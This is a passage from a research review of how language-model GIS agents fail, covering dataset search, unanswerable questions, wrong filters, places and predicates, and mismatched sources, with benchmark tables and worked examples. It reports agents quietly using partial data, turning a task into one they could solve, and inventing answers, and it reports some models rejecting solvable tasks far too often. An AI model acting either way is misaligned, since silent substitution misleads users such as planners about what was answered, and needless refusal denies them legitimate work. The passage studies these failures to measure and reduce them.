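| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 79.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.9% | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.6% | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 31.3% | 58.7 |
| Gemma 3n | 22.9% | 47.8 |

The best model therefore missed something in a third of the requests. The top models' partial scores, which run from 0 to 100 and also penalize unnecessary datasets, are much closer together. A typical failed list includes some of the right layers but omits at least one, so an agent working from it would have enough data to produce some output.

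Results worsened steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. Models were weakest on ambiguous place names, on words such as "current" and "recent", and on requests that mention a property but not the dataset that contains it, such as "How many people live near a hospital", which mentions neither a census nor tracts. This ranking of weaknesses is tentative because there were only three requests for each kind of difficulty. The models received no examples and no advice on how to break a request down, so a well-instructed agent might do better.

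Siebenmann and colleagues tested the next step, finding the datasets in a real catalogue. Their assistant answers questions using the city of Zurich's open data. It rewrites each question as up to three search queries in German, the language of the metadata, and runs an embedding search with each. A language model then selects any relevant datasets from the best matches. If there are none, the assistant tells the user and stops. Otherwise it passes them to a second stage, where a model writes and runs Python code.

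Siebenmann and colleagues tested 11 models on 199 questions, with 430 candidate datasets to choose from. Of the questions, 169 had a definite answer, and almost a third of these required two or more datasets. The other 30 could not be answered from the data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, finding 94% of the relevant datasets, correctly answering 98.2% of the answerable questions, and recognizing nearly all the unanswerable ones. Four models that were either open-weight or made by Mistral answered only 61 to 69% correctly.

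The 98.2% covers only the second stage. Siebenmann and colleagues scored the two stages separately and gave the second stage the correct datasets, so a failed search could not affect its answers. If a missing dataset always led to a wrong answer and the two stages failed independently, the combined rate would be about 0.94 × 0.982, or 92%. That is still high, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a strong model.

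The 30 unanswerable questions are also too few to show that refusals are reliable. Even a model that got all 30 right could still get up to about 10% of such questions wrong. The other questions were each worded to have one clear answer, whereas real users' questions are often vague.

Some of the remaining mistakes came from datasets that looked right. One question was what percentage of all public parking spaces were disabled spaces. The answer was consistently slightly off because some spaces appeared in two datasets. No model had invented any data, and a reader could find the cause in the code only if they knew about the overlap.

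A much larger catalogue is much harder to search. Yu, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called NASA-EO-Bench from 8,058 NASA datasets and 10,636 highly cited papers that used them. A language model wrote two requests of the form "I want to ..." from each paper's abstract, and the datasets the paper cites became the reference answer. Removing requests without a usable reference left 21,272 requests and 47,654 pairs of a request and a matching dataset.

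On 4,234 requests held back from training, an embedding search placed an average of 7.6% of the cited datasets among its first ten results (recall at 10), even though its model had already learned from NASA science texts. Plain keyword search did better, at 10.8%, probably because the names of missions and instruments are distinctive words. A small neural network trained on the other requests, combined with keyword search, reached 42.8%, so even the best method missed, on average, more than half of the datasets that the papers had used.

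These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Several satellite products measure rainfall, and a search that returns a suitable one gets no credit if the paper cited another. Yu, Sun and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each result measures the variable the request needs. The model judged that 14% of the embedding search's first five results met this test, and 34% of the best method's.

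Language models are better at sorting a short list. When Claude Opus 4.7 reordered the first ten results for 600 requests, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.301 to 0.350. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct dataset, so it is 1 if the top result is always correct and 0.5 if the first correct result is always second. In a separate run on 200 requests, Opus's score rose from 0.367 to 0.388 when it could also search the web and scientific papers. That gain is doubtful, because Yu, Sun and colleagues give no margin of error for it and Opus might have found the paper a request came from. Reordering also can't recover a dataset that the first search left out.

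The recall figures for Zurich (94%) and NASA (43%) cannot be compared directly. The Zurich questions were precise and their reference datasets were chosen by hand, while the NASA requests describe a research aim, and only the datasets that one paper cited count as correct. Still, an organisation with a few hundred well-described layers can reasonably expect an agent to find most of what it needs. The evidence does not support the same expectation for an agent searching thousands of scientific products with similar descriptions.

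### Questions that the data cannot answer

Sometimes the right response is to say that no suitable data exist. Diaz-Ireland and colleagues included a few such questions, for example about municipalities that don't exist or statistics from layers that the agent could only display. Krechetova and Kochedykov made such questions nearly half of their benchmark, GeoBenchX.

GeoBenchX has 202 tasks, 104 solvable and 98 unsolvable. They resemble requests that a development organisation might make for a report or briefing. One task, similar to the hospital question, is to count the people living within 1 km of a railway in Bangladesh. Krechetova and Kochedykov collected the first tasks from practitioners and publications, then used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to generate more from these. They designed the unsolvable tasks to look like solvable ones and then reviewed every task by hand. A task may be unsolvable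 because it lacks either data or a suitable tool, so the results do not only reflect missing datasets.

The agent had 23 tools for loading, filtering, combining and mapping data, and one more for rejecting a task, which it could call immediately or after looking at the data. Under its standing instructions, it had to treat data covering only part of the requested area as unavailable. It also had to avoid asking the user questions, continue until it had a result, and infer reasonable values for missing information. Those last three instructions discourage rejection, and some models may have followed them too readily.

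Krechetova and Kochedykov had three language models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0) compare the agent's tool calls with one or more reference solutions and score them as a match, a partial match or no match. They did not check the final numbers or maps. The published results average the three models' scores. On 44 tasks that people had also scored, Sonnet's scores agreed with the human scores in 91% of cases, GPT-4o's in 86% and Gemini's in 82%.

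That agreement is good but probably a little overstated, because Krechetova and Kochedykov tuned the judges' instructions on the same 44 tasks. The three judges were also among the seven models tested, and models may score solutions like their own higher. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore mean little.

The following results are from the first version of the paper. All seven models date from July 2024 to February 2025 and are now old, so the pattern is more informative than the scores.

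| Model | Unsolvable tasks rejected | Solvable tasks solved | Solvable tasks partly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 76% | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 16% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 46% | 43% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37% | 53% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 20% | 43% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14% | 50% | 23% |

Models that rejected more of the unsolvable tasks tended to solve fewer of the solvable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 76% and solved 21%, while Sonnet 3.5 rejected 37% and solved 53%. The reference solution to an unsolvable task is a single call to the rejection tool. On these tasks, o3-mini averaged about 1.2 calls, so it usually gave up at once, and Sonnet 3.7 averaged about 7.5. On solvable tasks, o3-mini's solutions were 59% shorter than the reference, which fits Krechetova and Kochedykov's remark that it rejected tasks more often than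 other models.

The trade-off does not always hold, and a more capable model can get better at solving tasks or at rejecting unsolvable ones without getting worse at the other. GPT-4o did better than Haiku 3.5 on both measures, with a clear lead on the unsolvable tasks, and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o mini on both. But the newer Sonnet 3.7 rejected far fewer unsolvable tasks than Sonnet 3.5 while solving about as many of the rest.

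An agent could miss a rejection without inventing an answer. The judges saw only the tool calls, so an agent that explained in its final message that the data were missing, but never called the rejection tool, could fail. An agent that used up its 25 rounds would fail too. Sonnet 3.7 did not reject 86% of the unsolvable tasks, so that figure is an upper limit on how often it invented an answer to them.

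A single overall score would hide this. An agent that rejected every task would be right on 98 of the 202, or 49%. When each model's two columns are combined, only GPT-4o beats that, with about 51%. On the 54 tasks about heat maps and contour lines, 41 of which were unsolvable, the same agent would score 76%, while the best model scored 61%. Any benchmark with unanswerable questions should report results on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as Krechetova and Kochedykov do.

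They also read through the failures and found seven types of error:

1. Misunderstanding shapes, for example by treating a polygon's centre point as the whole polygon, or assuming that the centre always lies inside it.
2. Relying on outdated knowledge, such as the membership of the BRICS group of countries before its expansion in 2024.
3. Filtering by a remembered spelling of a name instead of the spelling in the dataset.
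4. Handling data inefficiently, for example by merging a table with every US county before narrowing it to one state.
5. Skipping a geographic filter, so that a whole continent stays in the data when the user asked about one country.
6. Using whatever partial data were available instead of rejecting the task.
7. Changing the task into one that the agent could solve.

The paper gives no counts, so the most common type is unknown. Inefficient handling wastes time but need not change the result. The last two types are the most relevant to missing data, and both can produce answers that look helpful. In the hospital example, an agent with a layer covering only the largest city might use that city's five hospitals and report 31,416 people as the figure for the whole county. An agent with no population data might report that 12.6% of the county's land lies within 1 km of a hospital. That figure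 is correct, and in this county it equals the share of residents who live within 1 km, but it would greatly underestimate that share where people cluster around hospitals.

The agents made the partial-data error even though their instructions forbade it. A sentence in the instructions is evidently not enough by itself.

### Refusing too often or inventing an answer

When an agent refuses to answer, the user loses an answer that might have been right. If it refuses often, people stop using it or rephrase the question until they get a number. An invented answer does no harm at first, but it may later lead someone to put a clinic in the wrong place. Siebenmann and colleagues surveyed six experts in Zurich's city administration, whose main concern was that wrong information could damage public trust.

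A simple rule shows how the two costs interact. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer and c the harm of a wrong one, with a refusal counted as zero. Answering is worthwhile if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (b + c).

If a wrong hospital figure does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. A much lower threshold would do for a rough map in an internal memo, where a mistake does little harm.

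Which model is better also depends on the share of questions that have no answer in the data. Suppose a planning office asks 100 questions, of which 10 have no answer. At the rates from GeoBenchX, Sonnet 3.5 would solve about 48 of the other 90 and fail to reject about 6 of the 10, while o3-mini would solve about 19 and fail to reject about 2. Sonnet 3.5 would therefore give about 29 more right answers and 4 more possibly invented ones, which makes it the better choice unless an invented answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. If 50 of the 100 questions had no answer, Sonnet 3.5 would give about 16 more right answers and 20 more possibly invented ones, so o3-mini would be the better choice even if the harm only equalled the benefit.

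That calculation leaves out wrong answers to solvable questions, which could reverse its conclusion. Sonnet 3.5 failed completely on 28% of the solvable tasks and o3-mini on 69%. If all of Sonnet's failures were confident wrong answers and all of o3-mini's were refusals, then with 10 unanswerable questions in 100, Sonnet's 29 extra right answers would come with about 29 extra wrong ones. The break-even point would fall from seven to one. The real figure is probably between the two, but Krechetova and Kochedykov don't report how many solvable tasks ended in a refusal, which anyone choosing a model for this work needs to know.

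In Zurich, GPT-4.1 recognized unanswerable questions almost perfectly and still found most of the relevant data, which suggests that caution need not hurt an agent's performance on answerable questions so much. GPT-4.1 was newer than the models in GeoBenchX, and the Zurich questions were more precise, so the unanswerable ones may have been easier to refuse. The Zurich assistant's design may also have helped, because it decides whether suitable data exist before any analysis begins, and "no dataset found" is a normal search result. In GeoBenchX, one agent did everything, and it might already have loaded several layers by the time it noticed that data were missing. No study has compared the two designs with the same model and questions, though the experiment would be fairly inexpensive.

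How well refusal works outside such tests is unknown. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of the risks of language models in GIS, lists refusal when data are insufficient among the proposed safeguards. The review found no field test of this safeguard in a working system.

An agent in real use also has options that GeoBenchX ruled out. It can ask the user what counts as a hospital, or whether older census figures are acceptable. It can also answer a narrower question and state the limits of the answer: "31,416 people live within 1 km of the five hospitals in the city; the layer does not cover the rest of the county." The number is the same as in the partial-data error, but the planner now knows what is missing and can look for the other three hospitals.

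## Filtering on the wrong column, value or place

A filter keeps only the rows of a layer that meet a condition. The condition names a column and a value, and in geographic work often a place as well. In the hospital question, an agent might keep the rows whose "type" is "Hospital" and that lie inside the county. It can load the right layer and still get the column, value or place wrong. The result then has too few rows, too many, or the wrong ones, but it is otherwise an ordinary layer, so every later step runs normally.

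Some of the most detailed error counts come from research on non-spatial databases. Models write much the same filters for geospatial data, so the same kinds of error occur there, but the percentages may differ.

### Column names that nobody could guess

Published geographic data often has abbreviated column names. Han and colleagues cite "ACSHHBPOV", a column for the poverty rate. No model could work out that name from a request that mentions poverty. A wrong guess such as "poverty_rate" causes a visible error, so the agent can correct it in the next round.

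An agent that finds the column may still misread what it contains. "ACS" probably stands for the American Community Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau, and the rest of the name looks like "households below poverty". If so, the column may hold a count of households rather than a rate. An agent that mapped it as a rate would mark the places with the most poor households as the poorest, even if their poverty rates were low. Checking a few sample rows would often show which it is, since a value of 412 can't be a percentage.

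Picking a column that exists but is wrong is more dangerous, because the analysis can run without an error message. Suppose the tract table in the hospital example has the columns "POP10", "POP20" and "HH20", for residents in 2010, residents in 2020 and households in 2020. An agent that sums "POP10" reports 42,726 people instead of 50,265, as it would with an outdated census layer. If it sums "HH20", and the average household has 2.5 people, it reports 20,106.

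A query that filters on a non-existent column sometimes runs without an error. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, examined 4,602 incorrect SQL database queries written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, none of them geographic. If a query puts a non-existent column name in quotation marks, the database program SQLite can treat the name as text and still run the query. In another case, a query used a column called "disp_id" from a table of clients that had no such column. SQLite used a column of that name from elsewhere in the query, which made the condition true for every row, so the filter removed nothing. GeoPackage, a common file format for GIS layers, is built on SQLite, so an agent that queries such a file in SQL could run into the same problem.

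Error messages help a model correct queries that visibly fail, but hardly help with queries that run and return the wrong data. Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite any query that failed to run, returned nothing or returned missing values. Errors with tables and columns that didn't exist, or were in the wrong place, fell from 79 to 24, but errors in which the query returned the wrong column, or the right one in the wrong form, fell only from 115 to 111. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but a stronger one would face the same obstacle, because there is no sign that a query needs rewriting when it runs and returns rows.

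Rasters have a similar problem with bands, the separate grids that a satellite image stores for red light, near-infrared light and so on. In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, a loading tool returned only the first band. When the agent selected the fourth item to get the fourth band, it got the fourth row of pixels instead. GPT-5.4 detected that the values were wrong and searched for the cause for 35 rounds, but the cause was hidden inside the tool. Once the tool returned every band with a description, the same model produced a valid file in the third round.

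### Inspecting the data first

GISclaw's main defence is a rule that the agent must inspect each layer's columns, CRS and first few rows before any analysis. Han and colleagues tested the system with and without this rule. They report that the rule eliminated guessed column names and significantly improved the output of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. They give no figures for this test, so the size of the improvement and the benefit for stronger models are unknown.

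A companion rule makes the agent list the available files first. Eight failures in the 50 test tasks came purely from wrong file names. A model might use the name "CensusBlock.geojson" because the task mentioned census blocks, when the file was called "block.geojson". The rule eliminated these failures too.

GISclaw reports a headline success rate of 96% on those 50 tasks, which come from a benchmark that GIS experts designed. DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved this rate working as a single agent, and the other five models scored between 52% and 90% in the same setup. When Han and colleagues split the work between a planner and a worker, DeepSeek's success rate dropped to 32%.

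Every prompt also contained the expert's own workflow for the task, so the models only had to turn its steps into code. An analyst who already knows the method and wants help with the programming would be in a similar position, unlike someone who asks a question without supplying a workflow.

A task could count as successful even if its output was wrong. DeepSeek's successful tasks averaged 0.615 on a score from 0 to 1 for how well the output matches a reference. For vector layers, the score is based on the number of shapes, the CRS and the column names, but not the values in the columns, so a layer with population figures from the wrong census year could get full marks. Although the 96% is good evidence that an agent with these rules rarely gets stuck, it is weak evidence that the agent picks the right column when two are plausible.

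### Spellings, codes and map tags

Most software compares text exactly, so "Hospital" and "HOSPITAL" are different values. Suppose the hospital layer in the county example uses the first spelling for six hospitals and the second for the other two. A filter for "Hospital" keeps six:

6 × π × 2,000 ≈ 37,699 people.

A filter for "hospital", in lower case, keeps no rows if the data capitalizes the word. The agent then has no circles to draw and no tract pieces to add up, and in the Python libraries that most agents use, the sum of an empty column is 0. A user would not believe that nobody in a county of 400,000 people lives near a hospital, but zero would seem plausible as the number of people living within 1 km of a specialist burns unit. SQL is slightly more helpful because a sum over no rows returns a missing value, though a count still returns 0.

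Models often write such values from memory, as Krechetova and Kochedykov also found with place names. Looking at the data first doesn't always prevent this. In a task about rural roads in Japan, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B printed the land-use values, which included "RURAL", but its next piece of code filtered for "Rural" again. Han and colleagues suggest repeating the key values to the model just before it writes code. A larger model would probably make this mistake less often.

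Codes are harder because a sample of the data doesn't explain them. If a column contains 1, 2 and 3, the rows don't show that 1 means a general hospital and 2 a clinic. The explanation is usually in a separate document. An agent that guesses the wrong code still gets real rows, whereas filtering on a value that isn't in the column gives an empty result. Shen and colleagues found many queries that filtered on missing values. In a database of trading cards, for example, a query looked for the status "legal", but the only valid values were "Legal", "Banned" and "Restricted". Such values were the most common error that a person could spot without reading the user's question.

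Filters can also select the wrong rows when numbers are stored as text. Software compares text character by character, so it ranks "900" above "5000" because 9 comes after 5. A filter for tracts with more than 5,000 residents would then keep a tract with 900 and drop one with 12,000. Shen and colleagues describe the same mistake in a motor-racing database, where a query for the fastest driver ranked a speed of 91.610 above one of 257.320.

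Sometimes the right value is not in the data. One of Han and colleagues' tasks was mapping flooding on sinking land. The reference solution counts only land at least 200 cm below zero elevation, a threshold based on projections of sea-level rise. All six models instead counted all land below zero, which greatly overestimates the flooded area. Several also assumed the wrong CRS and produced nearly blank maps, but the other maps looked plausible. Inspecting the data could have revealed the right CRS but not the threshold, which is a matter of expert judgement. If an agent has no basis for choosing a threshold, it should request one or at least report the value it assumed.

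OpenStreetMap, a world map maintained by volunteers, combines most of these difficulties. It describes each feature with tags, which are pairs of a key and a value such as "amenity=hospital". Contributors can make up new tags, and *Geo-ReAct* (Al Nazi, Shang and colleagues) puts the number of distinct keys at 107,000. Some hospitals might have only the tag "healthcare=hospital", so a filter on the more common tag would give the agent a believable list with a few hospitals missing.

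The type of shape also matters. Al Nazi and colleagues point out that a database can store parks both as points and as polygons. A point has no area, so if the agent selects only the points and asks for the total area of parks, it gets zero and no error message. If it selects both, the total leaves out every park mapped as a point.

### How often queries run and return the wrong answer

*GS-QA* (Saeedan, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) is a large geographic test of such queries. It contains 2,800 questions, made from 28 templates, about places in the United States, such as which restaurant is nearest to a museum or how many hospitals are in a county. In one setup, a model reads a description of a database built from OpenStreetMap and writes a single SQL query, with no chance to correct it.

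| Result of the query | Ministral-3 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 20.2% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Incorrect output | 30.0% | 46.3% | 43.7% |
| Column not found | 25.9% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Another error that stopped the query | 22.3% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Timed out | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Ministral-3, a small model, named a column that didn't exist in about a quarter of its queries, while Sonnet did so in one query out of 30. But a larger share of Sonnet's queries ran and gave an incorrect output. Of the queries that ran, about 60% were wrong for Ministral, 58% for GPT-4o and 50% for Sonnet. The stronger models got more answers right mainly because more of their queries ran, and the queries that ran were only a little more likely to be correct.

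Not all of these incorrect outputs would mislead a user. For 200 of the 2,800 questions, the model needed facts from Wikipedia that the database didn't contain. Some of the outputs were probably empty, so the model could report that it had found nothing. Sonnet often did this and answered only about 71% of questions, averaged over answer types, so the 43.7% is an upper limit on its silent errors. The figures also don't separate wrong filters from wrong calculations.

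Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *GRIPS*, made that separation, though not for geographic data. They ran a simple question-answering system on two collections, one of Olympic athletes' records and one of 11 general databases. They read all 637 failures and gave each one label for the point where the query first went wrong.

| Where the query first went wrong | Athletes (484 failures) | General databases (153 failures) |
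|---|---|---|
| Linked the question to the wrong field, value, filter, part of a table or join | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| Found the right information but computed the wrong thing | 43.2% | 32.0% |
| Produced no usable query or answer | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Choosing the wrong information was thus more common than computing incorrectly, and outright breakdowns were rare. In one failure, a user asked about high schools in Monterey, and the query searched the "City" column when the reference answer used "County". Both columns contain that name, so the query would have returned a list of schools either way. In another, a user asked how many international medals the sport shooter Abhinav Bindra won in 2002, and the query returned 0 instead of 2.

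These shares are approximate. The top row includes errors in joining tables, which are not filter errors. The audit covers fewer failures than either of the two models in the paper's accuracy results would have produced, so it isn't clear which model it describes. Shen and colleagues found some wrong reference answers in the same collection of general databases, so a few of the 153 failures may have been correct answers. For the general databases, the top row's lead over computing errors is large enough to hold despite most of these problems. For the athletes, the lead is about 11 points, and another reader might have classified some of the failures differently.

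To reduce such errors, Mitra and colleagues use a rule-based program to match words in the question with fields and values in the data, and give the model a list of the matches before it writes its query. The full system was 11.8 percentage points more accurate on average than the simple one, but it also did better at choosing worked examples for each question. With the same examples, adding the list and a short summary of the input improved accuracy on the athlete questions by 3.85 points for one model and 2.80 for the other. Adding more information than this lowered accuracy.

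Al Nazi and colleagues report a much larger gain on geographic questions. They compared two agents that run Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same loop. The general agent can write SQL, revise it and look up columns with example values. Their own agent can also call tools that find a place, fetch a region's boundary, compute a distance or area, and translate a word such as "park" into the right table, column, value and type of shape. On Saeedan and colleagues' questions, the extra tools raised accuracy from 47.7% to 62.5% when the answer was a name, location or direction. When the answer was a number, and anything within 10% counted as right, accuracy rose from 24.1% to 69.8%.

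The general agent could inspect the data and still got three quarters of the numbers wrong, so being able to look is not enough. The new tools also do the measuring, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better filters. The translation tool relies on a list that the researchers compiled by examining the database, so getting the same benefit with another database would require a new list.

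### Finding the wrong place

Many places share a name. Several US states have a Douglas County, so an agent that filters a national table by county name alone will keep the rows for all of them. Suppose the county in the hospital example has a namesake in another state with 5 hospitals and the same population density. The agent would find 13 hospitals and report 81,681 people, and every row in its table would have the right county name.

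Tests tend to avoid place names that several places share. Saeedan and colleagues add the city and state to the name of each starting point, so that every question has one correct answer. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) did test shared names, using 14 models without tools. A typical question lists four cities called Nawābganj and asks which one lies at a given latitude and longitude. Average accuracy was above 95%. But a model that can roughly locate countries can work out the answer from the coordinates, and ordinary requests don't include them.

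Without such help, models tend to assume that a name refers to the best-known place. In another of Truong and colleagues' tasks, the model had to find the town far from the others in a list. One list included Rye in Australia. A model mistook it for the English town and chose it as the outlier without calculating any distances.

Counting places by region seems to be especially hard. In tests by Saeedan and colleagues, SQL written by Sonnet had an average relative error of 0.31 when counting places within a given distance of a point and 0.73 when counting places in a named region, with errors capped at 1. Both tasks only require counting points, so the extra difficulty probably lies in finding the region's boundary. The query may match the wrong region, no region, or a boundary stored as a line, which the software doesn't treat as enclosing any area. Al Nazi and colleagues' agent has a tool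 that fetches the boundary as a polygon for a related task, finding the largest lake or park in a named region. They saw their largest single gain on that task.

The membership of country groups changes over time. If a user asks for the total population of the BRICS countries, an agent may filter for only the five members that the group had before 2024. Krechetova and Kochedykov noticed this error. All five names match rows in the table, so nothing seems to be missing. An up-to-date list of European Union members would also be wrong for a 2015 total, because it would leave out the United Kingdom. The agent needs the membership on the date in question, preferably from a source that it can cite.

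Agents also filter by coordinates, often with a bounding box, a rectangle given by its lowest and highest longitude and latitude. The filter keeps whatever lies inside. A model may write the four numbers from memory. Masis and O'Connor (2025) tested this recall in *Coordinates from Context* by giving three models the name and country of a place from Wikipedia and asking for its centre or its bounding box. In a second test, the models got a description of an unnamed place, such as "about midway between" two towns, and the coordinates of the places the description mentioned.

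| Model | Centre from memory | Box from memory | Box from supplied coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 326 km | 333 km | 36 km |
| Llama 70B | 215 km | 222 km | 83 km |
| Llama 405B | 217 km | 264 km | 92 km |

Every model was much more accurate at locating an unnamed place from a description and real starting coordinates than at recalling where a named place is, though the first task sounds harder. The distances are average errors, which a few huge errors can dominate, so a typical recalled location may be off by much less than 200 km. Even so, a 20 km error would be enough to put a county's bounding box over its neighbour.

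A flipped sign can cause huge errors. Longitudes west of Greenwich are negative, but models from both families sometimes wrote 95.163 instead of −95.163. At the latitude of Houston, that moves a place from Texas to Tibet. If a model flips both longitudes of a box, a filter on Texan data finds nothing, and the agent may report zero. If it flips only the eastern one, the box stretches from Texas across the Atlantic to Tibet, and the filter keeps everything in the layer east of the county at the same latitude. In a layer that covers one state, that could be a believable number of rows. Masis and O'Connor saw fewer flipped signs with larger models and when they supplied coordinates.

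Supplying coordinates can lead to boxes that are too large. The models often used the outermost coordinates among the places mentioned as the corners of the box, and these places tend to surround the one described. Only 19% of the total area that Qwen 72B drew was inside the true boxes. An agent that filtered with such boxes would keep many rows from neighbouring places.

Looking places up is better than recalling them, but a lookup can also return the wrong place. Masis and O'Connor trained a smaller Qwen model for the task and gave it coordinates from three sources. Its average error was 136 km with correct coordinates from OpenStreetMap, 241 km with coordinates from Google's place search, and 628 km with coordinates that another language model recalled. An agent should therefore check that the returned place is in the expected state or country.

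Truong and colleagues tested the reverse by asking models which city lies at a given point. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 23.0% of the time. Models usually got the country right but often named a more prominent city in it. On average, the 14 models named 14.7% of cities correctly in North America but only 2.6% in South Asia. An agent with a place search can work without this knowledge, but needs it to notice when a result is in the wrong place, so a mistaken location in South Asia is probably more likely to go unnoticed than one in North America.

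### "Within", "touches" and "intersects"

Even with the right boundary, the agent has to decide what counts as inside it. Suppose a planner asks how many land parcels are in a flood zone, and five parcels are in or near it. The table gives the result of three common spatial predicates for each parcel.

| Parcel | Position | Within | Touches | Intersects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Well inside the zone | Yes | No | Yes |
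| B | Inside, with one edge on the boundary | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Half inside, half outside | No | No | Yes |
| D | Outside, with one edge on the boundary | No | Yes | Yes |
| E | Outside, some distance away | No | No | No |
| Number of parcels | | 2 | 1 | 4 |

"Touches" is the most misleading of the three. In GIS software, two shapes touch only if their edges meet and their interiors don't overlap. In everyday speech, a flood zone touches any parcel it reaches, so a planner who asks which parcels it touches would expect A, B, C and perhaps D. The software could return only D, which borders the zone but lies outside it.

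The choice of predicate also changes the total area. If each parcel covers 1 hectare, "within" gives 2 hectares and "intersects" gives 4. An overlay that cuts the parcels along the boundary gives 2.5. Only the overlay figure measures the flooded land, though the other two are correct answers to other questions. An insurer who wants every property that floods at all needs A, B and C, and none of the three predicates returns exactly that set.

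Benchmarks have to choose one interpretation of an ambiguous question. Saeedan and colleagues score "in" a region as "intersects" because rivers and long roads cross boundaries, though they acknowledge that "in" may more naturally mean containment. A model that chose containment for a question about roads would be marked wrong, even though its interpretation was sensible. The choice hardly matters for places stored as points, such as restaurants, because a point is almost never exactly on the boundary.

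Logicians have a finer scheme, RCC-8, with eight possible relations between two regions. The five parcels illustrate five of them. The other three are two identical regions and the two cases in which the zone lies inside the parcel. Ji and colleagues (2025) assessed how well language models understand shapes and relations of this kind. Saeedan and colleagues cite the work as finding significant limitations, while Masis and O'Connor cite it as evidence that models can reason about complex shapes. An agent has less need of this skill because the software works out how the shapes relate. The agent still has to choose the predicate that matches what the user meant, which requires knowing whether the planner cares about parcel D as well as understanding the eight relations.

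When the request leaves this open, the agent can ask, or it can report that two parcels lie entirely in the zone, one lies partly in it, and one only borders it. The planner can then choose the count that fits the purpose.

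## Sources that do not line up with each other

Two layers can each be accurate and still give a wrong answer when an agent combines them. For example, if the hospital layer stores positions in degrees and the tract layer stores them in metres, a program that compares the raw coordinates will find no hospital in any tract. Misalignment is an error like this in the relation between two correct datasets, so checking each dataset separately will not detect it. An unfit dataset, such as a count of workers when the question is about residents, is a different problem because it gives a wrong answer whatever the agent combines it with.

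### What can fail to match

| What disagrees | Two sources, each correct | Result of combining them |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate system | Hospitals in degrees, tracts in metres | No matches, or wrong ones |
| Axis order | Longitude first in one file, latitude first in the other | Places move to another part of the globe |
| Units | Ground height in feet, flood level in metres | A flooded street counts as dry |
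| Cell size | Residents per 100 m cell, flood depth per 50 m cell | Each resident counts four times |
| Date | This year's patients, residents from an old census | The rate is too high |
| Boundary edition | A table by old counties, a map of their replacements | A whole state drops out |
| Join codes | "01001" in one table, 1001 in the other | Seven states drop out |
| Areal unit | Poverty by district, schools by neighbourhood | The rate depends on how the agent merges districts |

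Axis order causes trouble because there are two conventions. The most common code for latitude and longitude, EPSG:4326, officially puts latitude first, but GeoPandas always stores longitude first. According to *Projections*, a page of the GeoPandas user guide, the library handles the difference when it reprojects. That doesn't help if an agent passes a spreadsheet's latitude and longitude columns in the wrong order. Swapping Oslo's coordinates puts the city in the Arabian Sea, and swapping Tokyo's gives an impossible latitude of about 140°. But Erzincan in eastern Turkey lies near 39.75° north and 39.5° east, so a swap moves it only about 35 km and it would still look right on a national map.

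Units can differ in the attribute columns as well as in the coordinates. A street 10 feet above sea level is about 3 m up, so a 4 m flood covers it with about a metre of water. An agent that subtracts 4 from 10 puts the street 6 units above the flood. Coordinates in feet are common in American city data. If the agent enters 1,000 for a 1,000 m buffer around the hospitals in such a layer, each circle has a radius of 305 m, and the total falls from 50,265 people to about 4,670.

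Suppose the county's population comes as a raster of 100 m cells, with 20 residents in each. To match it with a flood raster of 50 m cells, the agent splits every population cell into four, each of which should get 5 residents. If the agent instead copies the 20 into all four, it counts each resident four times and finds 201,062 people within 1 km of a hospital, about half the county. Copying would have been correct if the raster had stored residents per square kilometre instead of residents per cell. An agent can also combine cells from different places, because NumPy, Python's standard array library, adds two grids cell by cell if they have the same number of rows and columns, even if they cover different areas.

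Mismatched dates matter most in ratios. If 6,800 of a county's 400,000 residents were patients this year, the rate is 1.7%. Dividing by the 340,000 residents counted in an older census gives 2.0%.

### Buffers in degrees

The length of a degree of longitude depends on the latitude:

km per degree of longitude ≈ 111.32 × cos(latitude).

At 60° north the cosine of the latitude is 0.5, so a buffer of 0.009° reaches 1 km to the north and south but only 0.5 km to the east and west. This is the half-sized buffer that reduced the hospital total to about 25,000 people without raising an error. An agent can make this mistake by buffering before it reprojects, or while trying to fix a mismatch between layers. If the hospitals are in degrees and the tracts are in metres, the agent has to convert one of them. Converting the tracts to degrees makes the layers pass a check that compares their coordinate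 systems, but the buffer is still wrong. The layers need to share a coordinate system that also suits the measurement.

The error depends on where the data come from. The table moves the same county to other latitudes and repeats the 0.009° buffer.

| Latitude | City near it | Km per degree of longitude | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Quito | 111.3 | 50,265 |
| 30° | Cairo | 96.4 | 43,531 |
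| 41° | New York | 84.0 | 37,936 |
| 51.5° | London | 69.3 | 31,291 |
| 60° | Oslo | 55.7 | 25,133 |

A developer who tested an agent only on data from Kenya would probably never see the problem.

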